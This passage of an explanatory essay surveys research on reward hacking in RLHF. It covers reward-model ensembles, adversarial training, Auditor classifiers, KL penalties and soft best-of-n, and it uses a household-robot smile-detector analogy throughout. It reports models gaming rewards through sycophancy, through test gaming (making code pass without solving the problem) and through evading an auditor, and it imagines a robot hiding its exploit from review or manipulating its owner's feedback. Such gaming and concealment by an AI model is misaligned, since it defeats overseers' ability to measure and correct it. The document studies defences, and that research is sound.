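The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but differed much more when they picked the best of 64 summaries. Two of the largest models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared pretraining, and 26% if they didn't. The models disagreed more as reinforcement learning made the policy's answers less like the training data, which supports the basic idea of an ensemble. This increase was particularly large for models with separate pretraining.

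Separate pretraining also improved the results. The largest reward models chose one of 64 summaries, and a larger model compared it with a summary from the starting policy. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of five with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for the mean of five with separate pretraining.

The difference was clearest in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The table shows the quality of a chatbot's answers, again as scored by the larger model, after training with either a strong or a weak KL penalty.

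| Reward in training | KL penalty of 0.1 | KL penalty of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 1.51 | 1.22 |

Under the strong penalty, the choice of reward hardly mattered. Under the weak one, only the policy trained on the separately pretrained ensemble still gave good answers, and even it scored below the 1.75 that this ensemble had reached with a penalty of 0.05. With the largest reward models, both kinds of ensemble beat a single model but differed little from each other.

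The larger model had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead judged the answers with PaLM 2, which had not learned from those comparisons, they found more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

### Mistakes that all the members make

Eisenstein and colleagues then found that the trained policies had several strange habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people chose these about as often as they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news stories became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information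 contains few errors.

Their explanation is that an ensemble measures uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimates it for inputs far from the training data. Five models can fit the same examples and then all extend the same trend beyond them, such as the preference for longer answers that Gao and colleagues described. Similarly, if five smile detectors were trained on photographs of single faces, nothing in their training would prevent all five from scoring an image with forty mouths higher than an image with one.

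An ensemble also cannot detect errors that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a simple substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose five detectors each give an image a score of 6. The image may deserve 6, or it may deserve 0 while every detector overrates it by 6. The five scores are the same in both cases, so the designers cannot use them to work out which is true. They need an outside check, such as asking the person in the picture.

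Disagreement among members is an imperfect warning even of errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining was the cause.

### How many judges is a panel of four worth?

Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for the effective size of an ensemble. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as

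J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With ρ at 0, five judges count as five. With ρ at 0.5, they count as 1.7.

In an audit of models from three families, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At this correlation, the formula never gives more than 1.8 independent judges, however large the panel is.

The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the panel's errors against another learned judge. When that judge overrates an answer, all four panel members appear to underrate it, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that this inflates the apparent correlation if the judge's mistakes are independent of the panel's.

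*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that training on the mean of n reward models approaches training on the true reward as n grows. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on it. However, the proof assumes that the reward models are independent and that their scores are right on average. If training tends to produce detectors that score walls of mouths highly, their average will be wrong, and adding detectors will only make the error more consistent.

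The evidence on which rule to use is mixed. Coste and colleagues found the minimum and the penalised mean safer than the plain mean, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, and none of five alternative rules reliably picked more correct answers than the mean. Their test could have missed modest differences, because the model that wrote the answers produced at least one correct answer for only 41% of the problems. A cautious rule, such as the minimum, probably helps most when one member makes large errors that the others don't, as with the towel.

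### Can one network do the work of five?

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one large network shared by all members, gives each member its own small final layer, and takes the minimum of their outputs. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which small trainable additions throughout the network worked better than separate final layers. In both designs, the members get most of their features from the same network.

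Another method, WARM, averages the *weights* of several reward models and runs the resulting single network. For linear detectors this gives exactly the mean of their scores, because each score is a sum of weights times pixels. For deep networks it only approximates that mean, and the members must start from the same pretrained model.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other improved reward models on a bias that all the reward models preferred. During reinforcement learning, biased answers became more common with all three. They increased fastest with WARM, until every answer showed the bias. The WARM policy also won more than 90% of comparisons on quality, against 64% and 70% for the others, so it was the most effective at learning both the intended quality and the unwanted bias. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between members, but it keeps a preference they share.

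Some methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) was an early example, and Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, have a newer one. Their method samples several answers to a question. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before the answer crossed the average:

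safety margin = (distance of its score from the average) / (distance of its features from the average).

The features here are the inputs to the last layer. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but the first answer's features are at a distance of 2 from the group's average and the second's are at a distance of 10. Dividing score by distance gives margins of 0.25 and 0.05. The learner then gives less weight to the second answer, because a smaller change to the last layer could erase its advantage.

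In most of the tests, policies trained this way beat those trained with several other methods, including an ensemble with a penalty for variance. A larger reward model again scored the policies. But the method accounts only for errors in the last layer. If the earlier layers produce the same features for a wall of mouths as for a smiling person, the margin will be the same for both.

### What would make smile detectors differ?

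If shared origins cause shared errors, designers could choose members with different origins. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did this with four language models from different developers. One was the model in training, and the other three were frozen. Each estimated the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the reward was the average of their log probabilities. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, much as it had with a single judge.

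This is the most direct evidence that mixing model families is not enough. An average can rise when only some of the judges are fooled, so the result doesn't show that all four were. Using the lowest of the four scores instead might have given more protection. The judges also had a lot in common despite their different developers, since such models learn from much of the same public text.

The members of an ensemble can also be trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a set of comparisons, then used one as the reward and the other as a check. The policy improved according to both, but the first model's scores increasingly exceeded the second's as the policy moved away from its starting point. A second detector trained on other photographs could reveal errors in the same way.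 But both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the check could miss errors that came from that data. Splitting the data also leaves less for each member. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all of their data because reward models trained on less do worse.

A robot's detectors can use different sensors, whereas a language model's judges, like those in these experiments, all read the same text. A household robot could have a colour camera, a depth sensor, a thermal camera and a microphone, each with its own detector. A photograph of a grinning face might fool the colour camera's detector, but the depth sensor would show that the photograph was flat, and the thermal camera would show that it was at room temperature. To trigger all the detectors, an object would have to be warm, be shaped like a face and make pleased sounds.

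Fooling visual, thermal and sound detectors all at once seems much harder than arranging a towel on a chair, because of physics as well as differences between the networks. But the experiments with language models can't show how large the benefit would be, and a thermal detector that accepts any warm object would add little protection. A capable robot might also build a heated mask with a loudspeaker, or find that an existing doll comes close to fooling all the detectors.

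Errors in the labels would still affect all the detectors. Suppose the designers record people with all four sensors and ask someone to mark each recording "pleased" or "not pleased". If that person marks polite smiles as "pleased", every detector learns the same mistake. The bored guest on the sofa will then trigger all four, because she is warm and three-dimensional, and she laughs politely as well as smiling.

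## How much does adversarial training help?

Engineers who notice polite smiles mislabelled as "pleased" can correct the labels and retrain the robot's detectors. They can fix any other error they know about in the same way, but a capable robot may find errors they don't know about. In adversarial training, engineers try to find those errors first by alternating between searching for them and training the detectors on them.

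### The worst error within an allowed set

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the classifier with weights θ. L is the loss, δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes. For small colour photographs, S usually contains every change that shifts each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The inner step searches for the allowed change to each image that makes the classifier most wrong. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

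For a linear detector, the inner search can be solved exactly. The smile detector with 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 gave an empty sofa a score of −3. The worst allowed change raises this by 10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 3.1, which takes the smile probability from 5% to 53%. In general, the worst change raises the score by 8/255 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore shrinks a pixel's weight unless the pixel helps recognise smiles more than it helps an attacker.

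Deep networks have no such formula, so the inner search has to approximate. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten gradient steps and, after each one, pull back any pixel whose value has changed too much. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much compute as usual.

The program can also label images in the allowed set automatically. A photograph of a sofa still shows a sofa after every pixel has changed by up to 3%, so the program can reuse the original label. Somebody has to label any image that is far from every labelled photograph.

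This is why the method guarantees so little outside S. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 numbers. The allowed changes to one photograph cover at most (16/255)^3,072 of all possible images, or about one part in 10^3,694. With 300 million training images, the share is still below one part in 10^3,685. Most of the rest is static that no robot could produce, but it also includes every scene that nobody photographed, such as the striped towel and the wall of mouths, and a robot seeking reward can use any of these.

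### The record on photographs

Adversarial training works fairly well against attacks within the allowed set. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that classified 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and none under attack. According to RobustBench, the best adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues gets 93.7% right without an attack and 73.7% with one.

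To test whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated images. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network used just over 10^21 operations.

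People may not do much better. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people also label only about 90% of the attacked photographs "correctly", because roughly a tenth no longer fit their original label. So a 3% change can be enough to make a blurry photograph of a horse look like something else, and the free labels are sometimes wrong even inside S.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacks that researchers have thought of. Bunzel lists MeanSparse, a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.3%. A stronger attack designed to get around the modification lowered this to 73.1%. On CIFAR-100, the same modification appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.8%, but a stronger attack reduced it to 42.3%, according to RobustBench. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that when researchers first applied the standard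 attacks to more than 50 defended networks, they often found that earlier tests had overestimated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

### Hardened classifiers outside the allowed set

Salvatore and colleagues looked for images that a network confidently puts in a category, without requiring them to be close to any photograph. They started from static and changed it by gradient steps until the network gave the category a probability above 90%. They collected many such images and estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category.

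The volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so they conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people do. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a lower-dimensional set of images, but even for the most robust, the number of dimensions was still far from that of real photographs. The method probably exaggerates the gap, because a search that starts from static and stops at 90% confidence leaves much of the static in the image. Even so, a classifier that triggers reward is already vulnerable if someone can turn static into an image it confidently labels a smile.

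A search through realistic pictures is closer to what a robot could do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, controlled an image generator with 130 numbers. They took two hardened classifiers at a time and searched for a picture that the two would label with high confidence as different preassigned categories, such as lion for one and race car for the other. The search used only the classifiers' scores and tried at most about 11,000 pictures per run, which is as many frames as the household robot's camera delivers in about six minutes.

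The researchers then showed 1,008 of these pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two categories. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the pictures weren't especially ambiguous. The four classifiers predicted a person's answer between 49% and 51% of the time, which is about chance.

The 50% figure is partly a result of the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so a person can agree with only one of them, and the average over all four has to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other hardened classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This suggests that some errors are common to hardened classifiers and others are specific to the classifier under attack. A robot can exploit both kinds because it always searches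 against its own detector.

### An attacker that writes its own answers

Text has no obvious counterpart to the 3% limit, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of an answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore let the attacker write whatever it likes. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model with the reward

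R_1 − λ × R_2, provided that R_1 is above the average for ordinary answers,

where R_1 is the score from the reward model under attack and R_2 is the score from another reward model. An answer that fails the condition gets a much lower reward. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target likes and the other model dislikes, on the assumption that such answers are bad.

With λ at 10, the attacker gets 21 points for an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other model, and −18 for an answer that scores 2 on both. The attacker thus learns to avoid errors the two models share, which are also the ones an ensemble can't detect. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad answer if every reward model rates it highly.

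Researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare each attack with an ordinary answer. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, the attack succeeded, meaning the reward model scored it higher but people preferred the ordinary answer. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

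To make a reward model harder to fool, researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same question and labelled the ordinary answer as better, which required no further human judgements. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

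Language models trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. But in a test with a gold model, their best answers were only slightly better, so the main benefit was a later and milder decline. The whole procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

When Adv-RM's attack stops working, another attack may still succeed. The language models trained on the hardened reward model were in one sense a new attacker, since they were trained only to raise its score, without the second model, but they were probably a weak one. In the gold-model test, training a policy for too long produced a successful attack on an ordinary reward model in about 8% of cases, whereas Adv-RM's attacker succeeded in almost all of them.

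### Attacks left out of training

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested more directly whether hardening against one attack protects against others. They trained reward models against four kinds of change:

- small slips, such as misspelled, repeated or missing words;
- replacements of word fragments, chosen with the reward model's gradients;
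- unrelated sentences inserted into an answer;
- slight shifts in the numbers that represent each word inside the network.

For the first three, training penalised the reward model whenever the altered answer scored higher than the original.

The test used 100 questions, each with one good answer and three bad ones. The attacks edited the bad answers to make them outscore the good one, trying up to 256 versions at each step for up to 512 steps. The test included an attack that none of the reward models had trained against, in which a language model suggests replacement words that fit the context. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

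| Reward model trained against | Small slips | Gradient-guided replacements | Plausible replacement words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Small slips | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Shifts in the word numbers | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

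Training against small slips gave some protection against gradient-guided replacements, and vice versa. But the unfamiliar attack still succeeded 97% of the time against the reward model with all four kinds of training, though it took an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

The hardened reward models were still useful in ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues used them to train chatbots with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the KL divergence per word fragment stayed lower than with an ordinary reward model. Another language model compared answers from the larger chatbots. It picked the one trained with the hardened reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 40%, with the rest tied. With a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46% and 43%. The combined training lowered the reward model's average accuracy on normal answers only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

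These results are compatible with the 97% in the table, because a chatbot in training doesn't search as the attack did. The KL penalty keeps it close to fluent answers, and it doesn't try thousands of edits to one answer. A small improvement in robustness may be enough against such a limited search, but that gives little reason to think it would be enough against a learner that deliberately looks for inputs that set off its trigger.

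### An auditor inside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and add a second classifier, the Auditor. It reads the activity of the reward model's last hidden layer and estimates the probability A that an answer earned its score honestly. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores without alerting the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's new tricks. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

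reward = (reward model's score) × A^γ.

For genuine answers and exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, the Auditor's estimate A averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%.

The table shows results for one language model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy is measured by how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming by how often it makes its code pass the tests without solving the problem.

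| Reward in training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Reward model hardened with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did better than retraining on the same Hacker's answers, which suggests that the reward model's internal activity contains information about exploits that its score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models share biases from their training data, so they don't disagree about flattery.

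The researchers also used Auditors on exploits they hadn't been trained on. An Auditor trained only on long-winded answers reduced sycophancy from 72% to 42%, nearly as much as one trained on sycophancy, which reduced it to 38%. Training on sycophancy helped much less against test gaming, reducing it from 61% to 48%, while training on test gaming itself reduced it to 20%. Auditors trained on test gaming and tested on the other exploits, or the reverse, ranked a genuine answer above an exploitative one only 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

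The Auditor resembles an innate trigger because the researchers freeze it before the policy starts training. It is also a classifier, and it missed between 5% and 9% of exploits in their tests. They expect it to keep working during ordinary training, which is milder than facing a Hacker that was trying to evade it. But the Hacker and the later policy start from the same language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well an Auditor would detect exploits by a learner much more capable than its Hacker.

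### Updating the trigger during the robot's life

A household robot may become more capable for years while its smile detector stays the same. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a similar problem with checkers for mathematical reasoning. A checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes falls behind as the problem-solver improves and makes subtler errors. The paper's remedy is to keep training the checker against an opponent. The real robot arms that learned their tasks from images also needed a classifier that was continually updated through VICE, questions to a person, or both.

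The designers could do the same with the smile detector. Every evening, the robot might show its owner the day's highest-scoring frames and ask whether she had been pleased. If she says no to a frame of the towel, the detector trains on that frame overnight. The designers would also need to keep old examples in the training set, because a classifier can forget them. For this reason, Beigi and colleagues gave their Auditor a store of up to 1,000 earlier attacks.

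The trigger is then no longer fixed, and it is only as reliable as the answers that train it. The owner might say yes because she is tired of the questions, or because the robot brings her a cup of tea just before it asks. Like Hibbard's 2004 machine, the robot can gain by influencing her answers. A robot that already values the towel also has a reason to keep it out of the review, perhaps by taking it down before the score is among the day's highest.

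Some labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. If sensors on the doors establish that nobody is at home, every smile the detector reports is a false positive. The designers could use these frames as negative examples, which would train the detector to reject the towel, the wall of mouths and a film of smiling people. This works only as long as the robot can't interfere with the door sensors. It also doesn't help when someone is at home, because a reported smile might then come from the towel or from a person beside it. Frames from an empty house also can't train the detector to tell a polite smile from a pleased one.

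### Hardening the trigger before the robot starts

If the trigger has to stay fixed, the designers must find its errors before the robot starts learning. They could simulate a house without people, where every detected smile is an error, and reward an attacking robot for setting off the detector. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer in simulation repeated the mistake in reality, so at least some of the errors found this way would also occur in a real house.

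Adversarial training is difficult because the attacker has to find the errors that household robots will find over many years. Suppose one arrangement of objects in 10 million fools the detector, and the attacker tries a million arrangements at random. It has about a 90% chance of missing the error. A thousand robots that each try 100 arrangements a day will have tried 10 million after 100 days, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will have found the error. If the robots share what they learn, all of them can use it.

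A more capable learner would search better, so training against a weaker attacker that gets more tries may not be enough. The learner might read about how classifiers fail, notice which objects raise the score slightly, and combine them.

Unlike the robot, the designers can set pixels directly, run thousands of simulations at once and use the detector's weights to compute gradients. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use a reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model misjudges, and then retrain the reward model on those answers. But access to the weights doesn't guarantee the best attack. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, gradient-guided replacements took 94 steps on average to fool an ordinary reward model, while plausible replacement words took 49 without using the weights. The search that produced gibberish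 with higher scores than GPT-5's answers also used only scores.

Building a strong attacker is also risky. Beigi and colleagues found that training a Hacker only to game code tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%. A very capable attacker might likewise learn a general habit of fooling its evaluators, so its designers would have to keep it away from real households.

One compromise is to keep the trigger fixed during each robot's life and harden it between generations. Engineers would study the old robots' records, label the false positives and train a new detector for the next model. No robot could then change its own trigger, and the engineers would learn from false positives that robots had actually found in people's homes. However, each new model's detector would be hardened only against the errors its predecessors had found. If the new model were much more capable,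 the most dangerous errors would be the ones they had missed.

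## Is it better to limit the search or change what the trigger reads?

Designers who cannot find every error in the smile detector could leave it alone and limit how hard the robot optimizes for the detector's score. They could also change what the reward depends on, so that a towel or a wall of mouths no longer triggers it.

Researchers have tested several limits on optimization with language models, and one way of removing misleading features from a reward. Two other ideas are still proposals. One is a trigger that gives reward only when face, voice and later behaviour agree. The other starts with a crude detector and later replaces it with a concept the robot has learned.

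### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting policy. The robot earns 40 points in smiles for making breakfast and 100 for hanging the towel. Suppose the starting policy imitates human helpers. It makes breakfast on half of all mornings, hangs the towel on one in 10,000, and otherwise does chores that earn nothing. With a penalty of weight β, the rule from the wrong-drawer experiments gives the best policy by multiplying each starting frequency by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

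| β | Breakfast | Towel | Other chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 97.0% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 0.35% | 11.9% |
| 40 | 73.1% | 0.07% | 26.9% |

At β = 5, the penalty is too weak to stop the robot from choosing the towel. At β = 40, the robot almost never chooses the towel, but it also makes breakfast less often than it could have learned to. The penalty depends only on how rarely the starting policy took an action. A much better way of making breakfast that the starting policy used on one morning in 10,000 would therefore be penalized as heavily as the towel.

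The penalty also depends on the starting policy behaving acceptably. If the robot often does laundry and already hangs the towel on 1% of mornings, the towel's share at β = 20 is 26%.

Early stopping ends training before the true reward falls. The designers might ask the owner every week whether she is satisfied, and stop training when her answers get worse while the smile points keep rising. They need this second measure to know when to stop. Stopping also ends useful learning. In a robot that learns throughout its life, early stopping would mean turning off the updates to its desires, which has the problems Byrnes describes.

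### A cap on what smiles can earn

The detector's threshold limits each frame to one point, but a towel left on a chair earns a point in every frame. The designers could also cap the total points for smiles at, say, 40 a morning, so that the towel would be worth no more than breakfast. With β at 5, the robot would then hang the towel on about 0.02% of mornings instead of 97%. But without a KL penalty, the robot would have no reason to prefer breakfast, which is more work than hanging a towel.

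A cap also limits how large a penalty the robot will accept to get a false positive. Suppose it has to pass an open stairwell to fetch the towel, and the danger detector subtracts 50 points for this. A reward of 100 would make the trip worthwhile, but a reward of 40 would not. But once the robot reaches the cap, it has no further reason to please anyone, even if its owner would love a clean kitchen after breakfast.

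### Choosing less than the best-scoring plan

A robot could predict what its camera would show under each of 100 plans and have the detector score the predictions. Best-of-n sampling always chooses the plan with the highest score, even if that plan is to build a wall of mouths. *Soft best-of-n* chooses at random, with each plan's probability proportional to e^(λu). Here u is the plan's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores.

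With λ at 10, the robot builds the wall about 10% of the time, and its average choice beats about 90 of the 100 plans. With λ at 5, these figures fall to 5% and 81. Because the rule uses ranks, a plan that scores far above the rest is no more likely to be chosen than one that narrowly comes first.

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing λ. It needs a sample of answers for which both the proxy reward and the true reward are known. For any λ, it checks whether, among the answers the rule would tend to choose, those ranked higher by the proxy also have higher true rewards. If they do, a larger λ will raise the true reward, and if they have lower true rewards, a smaller λ will. At the best λ, the covariance between rank and true reward is zero.

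A controlled test used 60,000 generated answers to one prompt. The proxy reward equaled the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A second test used reward models with natural errors. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, with and without 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that followed. If the proxy reward always conflicts with the true reward, the best λ is 0, which means picking at random from the starting policy's answers.

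This is good evidence that a softer choice avoids overoptimization when somebody can measure the true reward. To calibrate the robot, the designers would need the owner to judge a sample of plans. If no plan in the sample fooled the detector, HedgeTune would return too large a λ.

Softer selection is also closely related to the KL penalty. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n with a randomly drawn n can almost match the best policy under such a penalty, without any training. At the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that policy's.

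### Discounting lessons that could easily be wrong

Designers can also limit individual steps of learning, as Ono and colleagues do with their safety margin. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus its group's average. The margin is small when a slight change to the reward model would flip the advantage's sign, and training would then push the policy in the opposite direction.

They write the margin as Δ and multiply each advantage by

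1 − ε/Δ,

where ε sets how cautious the method is. With ε at 0.1, an answer with a margin of 0.25 keeps 60% of its advantage. For an answer with a margin of 0.05, the factor is −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction. They set ε for each batch so that a fixed share of answers get a negative factor, 40% in one series of tests.

They trained language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts or follow general instructions. A separate, stronger model then compared the trained models' answers with answers written by people. The table shows how often it judged the trained model's answer to be better.

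| Task and model | Starting policy | Ordinary training | With safety margin | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
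| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

On the instruction task, ordinary training made both models worse, and the safety margin prevented this. The benefit was small for the 3-billion-parameter model on summaries, and in one case another method did much better. The researchers chose every method's settings using the stronger model's judgments, so this defence also relied on a measure of true reward.

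With Pythia 1B, the true reward under ordinary training peaked at a KL of about 100 and then declined. Stopping at that peak would still have given a lower true reward than training to the end with the safety margin. But the margin did not replace the KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty weight was 0.001.

The safety margin also addresses only errors in the sign, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge, and one very large score can distort training for a whole group. Suppose the robot tries eight things. The detector gives 18 to the towel, 3 to each of four real smiles and −1 to each of three empty rooms. The real smiles score below the average of about 3.4, so training discourages them. If the designers capped scores at 3, the average would be 1.5 and training would encourage the smiles again.

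### Requiring face, voice and later behaviour to agree

The towel still fires the detector under all these limits. A trigger that reads several channels could keep the towel from earning any reward. For example, the robot might get its points only if a face detector and a voice detector both fire and the owner later behaves like someone who was pleased, by finishing her breakfast and asking for it again. A film of laughing people could fool the two detectors, but it would not make the owner finish her breakfast or ask for it again.

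Waiting for later behaviour slows learning. If the owner asks for the same breakfast a day later, the robot has done hundreds of other things since and must work out which action earned the reward. The trigger would also miss more real successes than a single detector does, as would an ensemble that uses its lowest score.

The robot can also influence later behaviour. For example, the owner will probably finish her breakfast if the robot has hidden all the other food. A smile, a laugh and an empty plate may ordinarily be good independent evidence that someone is pleased, but they become worse evidence once a learner gains by producing all three.

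### Removing exploitative features from the reward

A score can also be misleading because of a few particular features of the input, which designers could try to remove. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, a separate paper from the one on the Auditor, did this for language models in four steps:

1. They took a language model trained with a reward model, and the model it had started from. A new network received one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learned to pick out the trained model's answer. Its score served as a reconstruction of the reward.
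2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, broke the new network's last layer into such features. Each feature adds a fixed weight times its activity to the score, so people can read the score as a sum of separate items.
3. Using a small set of known exploits, typically 100 to 500 answers, they marked the features that raised the score far more than usual, by over two standard deviations.
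4. They retrained the language model on the score without the marked features, or with those features' contribution turned into a penalty.

For long-winded answers, they found 22 such features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists.

They compared the method with a KL penalty and with reward clipping, which is a kind of cap. The first two columns of results in the table come from an artificial test of overoptimization, and the last two from a test of excessive caution, in which a model should answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones.

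| Treatment | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

Changing the reward worked much better here than limiting the search. But the comparison favoured IR3, because it used labelled examples of the kinds of exploit the tests measured, and the KL penalty and clipping did not. The retraining also included a KL penalty that kept the model close to its previous behaviour, so the best results came from using both approaches. The table gives only one setting for reward clipping, so it is weak evidence about caps in general.

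The designers of the smile detector already have its reward function, so they could skip the reconstruction and examine the detector's features directly. If the towel scores highly because of its stripes, removing a stripe feature might solve the problem. The wall of mouths is harder to fix, because its score probably comes from the mouths, and the detector has to respond to mouths to recognise real smiles.

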